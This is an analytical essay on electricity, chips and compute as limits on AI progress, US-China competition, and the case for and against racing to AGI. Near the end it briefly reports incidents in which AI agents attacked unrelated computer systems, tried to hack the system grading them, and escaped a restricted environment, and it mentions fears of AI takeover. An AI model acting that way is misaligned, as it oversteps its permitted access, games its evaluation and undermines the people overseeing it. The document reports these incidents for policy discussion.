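Growth in compute has slowed since 2023, but that year was unusual. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed again since then, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may partly reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin.

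The leading developers are growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year. But the leaders can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to 77% of its previous speed, so two years' worth would take 2.6 years.

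Money explains much of the industry's growth rate. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Together these allow computing to grow about 2.2 times a year, close to the rate Epoch found. Faster growth would be hard to pay for. Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together were on track to spend more on AI than their operations brought in.

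Chips are scarce too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that demand still exceeds supply, and the hourly price of renting chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026. If electricity were the main limit on chip sales, buyers would delay orders and chipmakers would have chips left over. There is little sign of that. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

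Power shortages could still be delaying the use of chips after they are sold, which sales figures would not show. Epoch estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if chips take three months to go into use, or 12 million if they take six. Waiting three more months for electricity would therefore have cut the world's working compute by a quarter.

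The slowdown since 2023 is therefore poor evidence of a power shortage. It looks more like the end of a surge, after which money and chips limited the pace. Trouble getting power may well have delayed individual sites, and the cost and risk of those delays may have made companies invest less.

### Building AGI and using it widely

How much a shortage would delay the first AGI depends on how far away AGI is. The table shows the delay if the power supply stopped growing today.

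| Time to AGI without a freeze | Algorithms improve as before | Algorithms improve half as fast | Algorithms slow as much as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 5.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 8 years | 19 years | 35 years |

The delay would almost certainly be smaller. Companies are already building sites that will keep adding power until at least early 2028, and they could give their largest training runs a bigger share of the power they have. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, a power shortage will hardly delay it. If AGI is ten years away, there is time to build power plants, and a freeze lasting the whole decade is very unlikely.

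Other limits would cause some of the delay anyway. If money and chips would have held growth in training compute to 2.5 times a year, a freeze on power would make each year's progress take about 1.4 years instead of 1.8.

Power matters more for using AGI widely, because every task needs electricity. Even so, a fixed supply would support more work each year. If each AI worker needs eight H100s, the most pessimistic assumption about hardware needs, a gigawatt supports about 350,000 workers. If better chips and algorithms cut the energy per worker 4.2-fold each year, the same gigawatt would support about 26 million after three years. That rate of improvement may be too low, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year.

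Demand may grow even faster, as it has in recent years. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) added AI to a standard model of the energy system and the economy. In its main scenario, AI data centers in the United States use about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, around 10% of the country's electricity.

That scenario assumes that when incomes rise by 1%, demand for AI computing rises by 2.5%. If demand rises by 3.5% instead, AI uses over 2,000 TWh in 2050, nearly half of what American power plants produced in 2025. If AGI made the economy grow much faster, the increase could come sooner. Changing the assumption about how strongly people respond to prices changes projected electricity use by no more than 5% in either direction.

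A country short of power would probably use AGI first where it made the most money or mattered most, such as in AI research, software and defense. Most offices and schools would have to wait or use weaker models.

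## Does China's larger electricity supply decide who leads?

China generates far more electricity than the United States and is adding to its supply much faster. It could easily power an AI industry as large as America's, but it can't get enough advanced chips to build one. For now, the extra electricity does little to close its compute gap with the United States.

### The "electron gap"

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, warned the White House in October that the United States could not keep its advantage in AI if its "electron gap" with China persisted. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. China added 429 GW in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) put China's pace at more than 8 GW a week.

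The case is strongest as a claim about timing. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a country that already has them could put new chips to work sooner. The United States also can't add supply quickly, because it imports many of its transformers, some of them from China, as an engineering professor in Singapore told Yew and Wen. Elon Musk predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. On this view, China's lead in power will outlast the American lead in chips.

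OpenAI had its own reasons to sound the alarm. The same letter asks for tax credits for data centers and faster environmental permits.

### The two power systems

The Chinese figures below come from the government, and the American ones from EIA.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | 4,429 TWh |
| Growth in electricity use in 2025 | About 490 TWh (5%) | About 86 TWh (2%) |
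| Total capacity | 3,890 GW | 1,281 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | About 540 GW | 53 GW |

China's total capacity grew by 16.1% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* reports that most of the new capacity was solar (315 GW) and wind (119 GW). Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of the year but only 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). That implies they ran at about 16% of capacity, so the 434 GW of new wind and solar should produce about 70 GW on average. The other 105 GW or so of new capacity might add another 50 GW if those plants run as much as existing ones.

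The correction cuts China's 540 GW to about 120 GW. It cuts the American figure by at least as much proportionally, because most new American capacity is solar and batteries, so China's lead in new supply remains around ten to one. Its lead in the growth of electricity use was smaller, about six to one.

In 2026 China's generating capacity kept growing faster than its output. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives the official capacity at the end of October as 4,160 GW, up 10.9% in a year. But the average plant had run for 2,406 hours since January, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. Output from larger producers rose only 1.8%, though that figure excludes small solar installations.

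China could meet a large new demand from AI by running the plants it has already built more of the time. In 2025 it had about 2,000 GW of coal, gas, hydroelectric, nuclear and other plants besides wind and solar, and they produced a little under half of what they could have. Raising that by five percentage points would supply another 100 GW on average, as much as Ostrovsky forecasts for all American AI in 2030. However, some of those plants are already in use when demand peaks, and burning more coal would add to pollution.

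China also plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030. That is about 300 GW a year, well below its 2025 pace but several times the American pace.

### Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which shows roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. Moving fans and water vapor showed which buildings were operating. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming chips enter use four months after sale.

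They estimate that the campus is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or 13% at the top of the range. A broad search of Chinese sites found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

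Horinger doesn't seem to be short of power. Its four finished AI buildings can cool 286 megawatts of computers, but the three in operation use about 170. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the area. It projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

### Why China is short of chips

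Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled supplies. Chinese processors are also weaker. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

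The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, a chip from 2022. It is also weaker than Huawei's older 910C, many of whose processors reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei gave the 950 smaller processors, probably because SMIC can make small ones with fewer defects.

Huawei shelved a worldwide launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If China were short of electricity rather than chips, Huawei would have chips to spare.

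### Each country's share of world compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies can use.

| How China gets the compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Rented compute is the largest and least certain part. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, came to nearly the same total.

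Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11%, but it measures compute by the power the chips use, which would raise China's share if Chinese chips are less efficient. It assumes that China's share will reach 15% by 2031.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their chips serve foreign customers, including Chinese ones, so the American and Chinese shares overlap.

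Their 71% comes to about 14 million H100 equivalents. If a power shortage kept half of those idle, the five companies would still have about 7 million running, two and a half times as many as all of China can use. An American power shortage alone would have to be extreme to put China ahead.

### A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip

Less efficient chips need more power for the same work, so cheap electricity partly offsets export controls. Suppose a Chinese company and an American one each want as much computing power as 1 million H100s. The Chinese company uses Huawei's 910C, and the American one uses Nvidia's B300.

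| | Ascend 910C | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents per chip | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Chips needed | 1.3 million | 400,000 |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 1.5 kW | About 2 kW |
| Power for the servers | 2.0 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Power with cooling and other equipment | 2.6 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Yearly electricity bill at $80 per megawatt-hour | $1.8 billion | $0.7 billion |

The 910C's power figure comes from the Horinger estimates. The B300's figure is an assumption based on a rating of up to 1.4 kilowatts for the chip alone. The totals for both sites include an extra 30% for cooling and other equipment.

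The Chinese company needs two and a half times as much power, so its electricity bill would match the American company's if it paid 60% less per kilowatt-hour. Its site would still cost far more to build. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100 equivalents, a Chinese site with a million would cost about $79 billion. The American site would cost about $35 billion at Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt of servers. Even 20 years of free electricity would save the Chinese company $36 billion, less than the extra cost of building its site.

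To match the five American companies' 14 million H100 equivalents with Huawei's 910Cs, China would need about 37 GW, or 320 TWh a year. That is 3% of what China generates, and less than the growth in its electricity use in 2025. But at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, making the chips would take 16 years.

The gap in power efficiency may also grow. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation that includes the B300. If so, a company using 910Cs would need more than 13 times as much power as one using Rubin chips to do the same work.

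### When would electricity become decisive?

Freer chip exports would be the fastest way for China to turn its spare power into compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that importing 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce with its own chips until 2028 or 2029. The imported chips would need roughly 4 to 5 GW, less than half a percent of China's average electricity output. American companies would probably wait longer than Chinese companies to connect the same number of chips.

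Both governments are moving in the other direction. Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed AI chips to China, after $2.4 billion of sales in its latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centers using controlled chips to get a license to provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users. If the rule ended all renting, China would lose over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

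Smuggled chips help China, but too few have been smuggled for its larger electricity supply to decide who leads. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that China smuggled in the equivalent of 312,000 H100s in 2025, about a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Smuggled memory would also let Huawei make more chips. But Epoch estimates that Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produces in 2028.

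The third way is for Chinese factories to catch up. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Weak chips would then be a bigger problem for China than the shortage of memory. Cheap power would help most then, because China could make up for weak chips by running more of them.

Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking layers of transistors, but the first Ascend chip made that way isn't due until 2030. By then the United States will have had several years to build power plants.

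Chinese chips may already be good enough to train large models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Even if the claim is true, China needs many more such chips before power becomes its main limit.

### Keeping up by copying

Chinese developers have stayed closer to American ones than their compute would suggest, partly through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves compute and electricity because the stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and training that produced those answers. A country that keeps up this way therefore has less need for a power advantage.

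Distillation requires a stronger model to copy and access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. In October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible.

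Nine months is close to the result of a simple calculation. China has about a sixth as much compute as the rest of the world. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a developer with equally good algorithms and a sixth of the compute would be about eight months behind. If China had only a twenty-fifth as much, roughly Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, the lag would be about 15 months. These figures are rough because they compare whole countries, while a lead in AI depends on how much compute the best developers can put into research and training.

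Chinese developers can also learn from published research. Even if China stole a finished model, as Aschenbrenner feared it might, it would still need chips to run the model.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Lehane told the White House that China aims to overtake the United States and lead the world in AI by 2030, which resembles the goal the State Council set in 2017. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats advanced AI as what is really at stake in the chip controls and describes a Chinese "counterstrategy".

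Some Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models. Moonshot AI, for example, went abroad for most of its Nvidia computing, using data centers outside China, and Parekh writes that this was vital to training its Kimi K3 model. But a company's ambitions aren't necessarily the government's, and a country can lead the world in AI without reaching AGI first.

China's new power plants are also weak evidence of a race to AGI, because China would have needed much of the capacity without AI. OpenAI presents the plants as part of China's pursuit of AI leadership, but S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) attributes the growth in electricity use in 2025 to services and households.

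China's chip policy suggests its government values self-reliance more than speed. It has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably take every good chip it could get. But it might accept a slower start if it expected the United States to cut off supplies later.

China also hasn't gathered its chips in one place. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910Cs and 600,000 of its 910Bs, together equal to around 890,000 H100s. A data center with all of them would have exceeded Meta's Prometheus, the largest in May 2026, and China could easily have powered it. But Horinger received only about 11% of the 910Cs. Customers may have needed the rest for other work, and connecting so many chips is hard. Satellite searches could also miss a secret site. Still, a crash program to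 build AGI would probably have concentrated more of the chips.

This evidence fits Transformer's view that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching AGI first. China's policy could change, though, if its leaders came to believe that AGI was near and would decide the balance of power.

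## Would racing to AGI make the United States safer?

Even if the United States has enough electricity to race to AGI, advocates of racing still have to show that the first country to get there would gain a lasting advantage, and that coming second would be more dangerous than hurrying.

### Would a lead last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its own four years later. Only the United States had the bomb during those four years, but that didn't stop its main rival from building one.

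In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect leads in AI to be even shorter. They argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, because each side can keep adding capabilities. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission.

They also argue that a leader's progress tends to help its rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of American models. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three Chinese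 companies.

Some technological leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades because it depends on factories and practical know-how that nobody can download. The American lead in AI chips is more like that, so leaks are more likely to erode a lead in algorithms than a lead in the capacity to run AI.

The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI, unlike a bomb, can help design better versions of itself. Suppose American AI becomes good enough to speed up research tenfold, and Chinese AI reaches the same point six months later. In those six months, American developers would make as much progress as they used to make in five years. China would then speed up too, but it would stay behind by that same amount of progress for as long as both kept up the new pace.

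So a lead of months could become an enormous gap in ability. The gap would shrink once American progress slowed, and Arbel and Tokson expect it to slow soon. They point to diminishing returns in most technologies, and to limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity that might favor China. But they are wrong that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added 429 GW, about a third of American capacity. And as long as China is short of chips, a power limit in the United States won't do much to help China catch up.

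Even an enormous lead in AI might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once, without having tested the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

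Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would bring sensors, drones and interceptors good enough to defeat all this. Nobody can rule that out, but a president who acted on it would be risking American cities on weapons never tested against a real nuclear attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that these premises count against it. They assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They don't claim that the first country with AGI would gain such an advantage, since a country might benefit most from AGI by spreading it through its economy, which doesn't require building it first.

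The first danger they describe is war. If American superintelligence would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. It could attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Better American security could make an attack more likely, because China has less reason to attack the project if it can steal the technology.

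Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all of them:

- **China doesn't realize what is at stake.** In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States keeps its progress secret.** China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- **China thinks it can win.** The race would then be very close, and neither side could spare time for safety.

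The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its developers. Loss of control would also be more likely, because AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive lead. That speed would leave little time to develop new methods of control and might make the old ones useless.

The third danger is that winning the race could end American democracy, which the race is meant to protect. The company, official or agency that controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this danger because a fast, secret project leaves little room for public oversight.

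This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is much weaker against the White House, which wants market share and influence over standards and can pursue them without believing in a decisive advantage. But someone who expects only those gains also has less to fear from coming second and less reason to accept great risks.

The prediction of war is the least certain part. An attack on American data centers could bring American retaliation, and China hasn't acted as if it expects superintelligence to decide its fate soon. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, points out that what leaders believe matters more than what AI can do, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first. He suggests reducing that danger by making data centers harder to destroy, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals transparency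 or shared technology.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper based on an idea by Leonard Dung, reaches a similar conclusion but disputes the premises. It argues that racing makes nuclear instability more likely and safety research less effective, and that the winner might never gain a decisive advantage. Its most useful point is that if the reason to race is to prevent China from dominating the world, an agreement that prevents anyone from doing so serves the same purpose. Such an agreement would also protect the United States without alarming China.

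The paper is more cautious about deterrence, which it says might help if governments design it carefully. A threat to sabotage any country that came close to superintelligence could discourage racing, but it could also start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. Cooperation avoids that problem, but it protects the United States only if China keeps to the agreement.

### Does speed help or hurt safety?

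The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten the dangerous period before AGI. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so prevent misunderstandings.

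The argument depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe enough about each other's progress, for example from published test results and the amount of compute in use. A race gives them reasons to hide this information, and Kreps concedes that an open country could end up at a disadvantage against a secretive rival. The argument also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would shorten it very little.

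Aschenbrenner gives a different reason for speed, which is that a country far ahead can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without losing its lead. But the time available for safety work depends on when the rival reaches AGI. If China would reach AGI in 2030, the United States has until then to make its own AI safe, whether it builds AGI in 2027 or 2029. Moving faster can't delay China, and leaks could help it get there sooner. Suppose racing gets the United States to AGI a year sooner, while leaks speed China up by six months. The American lead would grow by six months, but the United States would have six months less to make its AI safe.

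However, a year with a powerful model might teach safety researchers more than two years without one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their risks at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a good reason to reach powerful models early, provided developers then slow down. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, gives reasons to doubt that they would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days or weeks to test a model.

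Slowing China's progress with chip controls avoids this trade-off. It delays China in reaching AGI without making the United States get there sooner, so it adds to the time available.

### When is racing the best choice?

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. In their example, American officials think their project has a 10% chance of escaping human control. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They go ahead because that seems the smaller risk. If they thought the chance of China building it was below 10%, they would do better to stop.

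The next table adds China's choice. Winning is worth 10 points, losing is worth 2, and both countries holding back is worth 7 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 6. Each cell lists the American score first. These scores do not yet include any risk that racing causes a catastrophe.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
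| **United States races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (10 rather than 7) or races (6 rather than 2). The same is true for China, so both race and get 6, although each would get 7 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that each country that races might cause a catastrophe that leaves both countries with a score of 0. If the risk is 40% for each racing country, a country that races alone scores an average of 10 × 0.6 = 6. If both race, both projects have to avoid catastrophe, so the average falls to 6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 2.2. The table shows the American scores at different levels of risk.

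| Risk from each project | If China holds back: race or hold back | If China races: race or hold back | Best American choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 or 7 | 6 or 2 | Race |
| 10% | 9 or 7 | 4.9 or 1.8 | Race |
| 40% | 6 or 7 | 2.2 or 1.2 | Do what China does |
| 70% | 3 or 7 | 0.5 or 0.6 | Hold back |

When the risk is below 30%, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Between 30% and 67%, racing is best only if the other country races too. This is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman describe the real situation as one. Above 67%, holding back is best even if the other country races.

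The scores are invented, so the exact percentages mean little, but changing the scores shows which beliefs matter:

- **The value of winning.** If winning is worth 8 instead of 10, the 30% threshold falls to about 13%. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for racing even if nothing else changes.
- **The cost of losing.** If Chinese dominance is as bad as catastrophe, no risk short of certainty makes it better to hold back while China races.
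- **The odds of winning.** If the United States would win nine times out of ten, China does better to hold back from a race with it once the risk passes 29%. The table leaves out China's option of attacking instead.

The scores Katzke and Futerman choose make it easier for them to conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their table, each country gets 10 if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 2. They defend these scores by citing the three dangers, but an advocate of racing who puts the risk at 5% and places a high value on winning would reject them. Nobody can measure the risk in advance, so the disagreement will be hard to settle.

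Their argument that an agreement doesn't need perfect verification is stronger. The two governments need less trust in each other when both believe racing is more dangerous. At a 40% risk, the United States does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 49% chance that China will too. At a 50% risk, a 20% chance is enough.

### What would winning consist of?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what they would do the day after they won. In the essay's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders realize their mistake, declare an emergency and begin a crash program. By then they know that AGI is possible and something about how to build it. For perhaps a year, only the United States has millions of AGIs, and it has to decide how to use them.

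Branwen lists several things the United States could do with a lead over China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek international approval for air strikes on China, buy China off by licensing the technology to it, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%. Hacking and air strikes risk war, licensing gives away the lead, and doing nothing lets it run out. Branwen doesn't accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, because any plan they suggested would probably be one of these.

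The American nuclear monopoly raised the same problem. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but Branwen says it was never going to happen. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on who may build superintelligence. The history of the 1946 offer suggests that a rival may turn down such a deal if it expects to catch up. To make China accept, the United States might have to threaten force, and the threat would work only if American AI could defeat China's nuclear weapons. If it could not, the United States would have to negotiate with China after the race anyway, under greater time pressure and with more dangerous technology on both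 sides.

An advocate of racing could reply that even a temporary lead of a year might let the United States fix weaknesses in its computer systems, prepare vaccines against engineered diseases and find ways to keep AI under control. Those would be real gains, but they depend more on a head start in defense and safety research than on reaching AGI as early as possible.

### Can the leading companies slow down?

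In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies began asking for limits on the race. In September, Dario Amodei called for Anthropic and its competitors to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

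The plan has three steps: put outside evaluators inside AI companies, have democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because it might let an authoritarian country build powerful AI first.

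OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a restricted environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

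OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model with low perplexity usually gives a high probability to the word that comes next.

On December 4 Anthropic responded by publishing its own figures for a closely related measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three problems with using this one as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because models learn many of their skills in a later stage of training. Companies could also game it, and a limit on it would encourage them to put more effort into that later stage.

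Neither proposal is close to a working agreement. OpenAI's doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Limits written by the leading companies could make it harder for others to catch up.

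The proposals weaken the racing argument's claim that American developers must go as fast as they can. OpenAI paused and remained among the leaders. But American companies can slow down on their own only by about as much as they lead China, and DeepSeek researchers reportedly put that lead at three to six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. To get that much time without losing the lead, the United States would have to slow China with stricter chip controls or persuade it to slow down too.

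The American government has done little to arrange this. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). OpenAI still wants the United States to lead in creating international standards, as it proposed in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

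### What could a power limit justify?

People who agree that the United States is short of power can still draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

| Response | What its supporters also have to believe |
|---|---|
| Build power faster | More power would speed up American AI, and the benefits outweigh the added risk |
| Build with allies | The same, and data centers abroad would be quick to build and safe from spies and hostile governments |
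| Use the delay to negotiate and verify | Racing is very dangerous, China might agree to limits, and each side could detect cheating |

The United States can build power faster without racing to AGI. Most AI electricity goes to serving customers and running experiments, and the country could use more of it for ordinary AI services while limiting the most advanced models. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the race, think an industrial policy built around energy and chips may be sensible. Emergency measures are harder to justify, because they require believing that a few months' delay could deprive the United States of a decisive advantage and that power is causing the delay. In late 2026, money and chips seemed to be limiting the industry at least as much as power was.

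Building with allies makes most sense for people who want democracies to lead but don't think the United States must do it alone. Allies could run finished models for their own citizens, which would free American electricity for training without sending the most valuable secrets abroad. They could also make an agreement on limits more effective, because a company that disliked American rules would have fewer places to move. An advocate who expects one country to dominate all others has more reason to keep the whole project at home.

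A power shortage could also give governments time to negotiate. If American developers got no new power and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress that would otherwise take two years would take about 3.6. The extra 1.6 years is roughly what Amodei wants for safety work. Real shortages will be much milder, but China is short of chips, so for a few years neither country can expand as fast as it would like. Each would give up less by agreeing to limits now than it would if it had plenty of power and chips.

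But a delay helps only if someone uses it well. A company waiting for electricity may spend the time improving its algorithms, and the shortage could also slow safety research, which needs compute too. The delay would end when new power plants opened, even if no one had reached an agreement. Negotiators would therefore want limits that could remain in place after the shortage.

### Can electricity slow or reveal an AI project?

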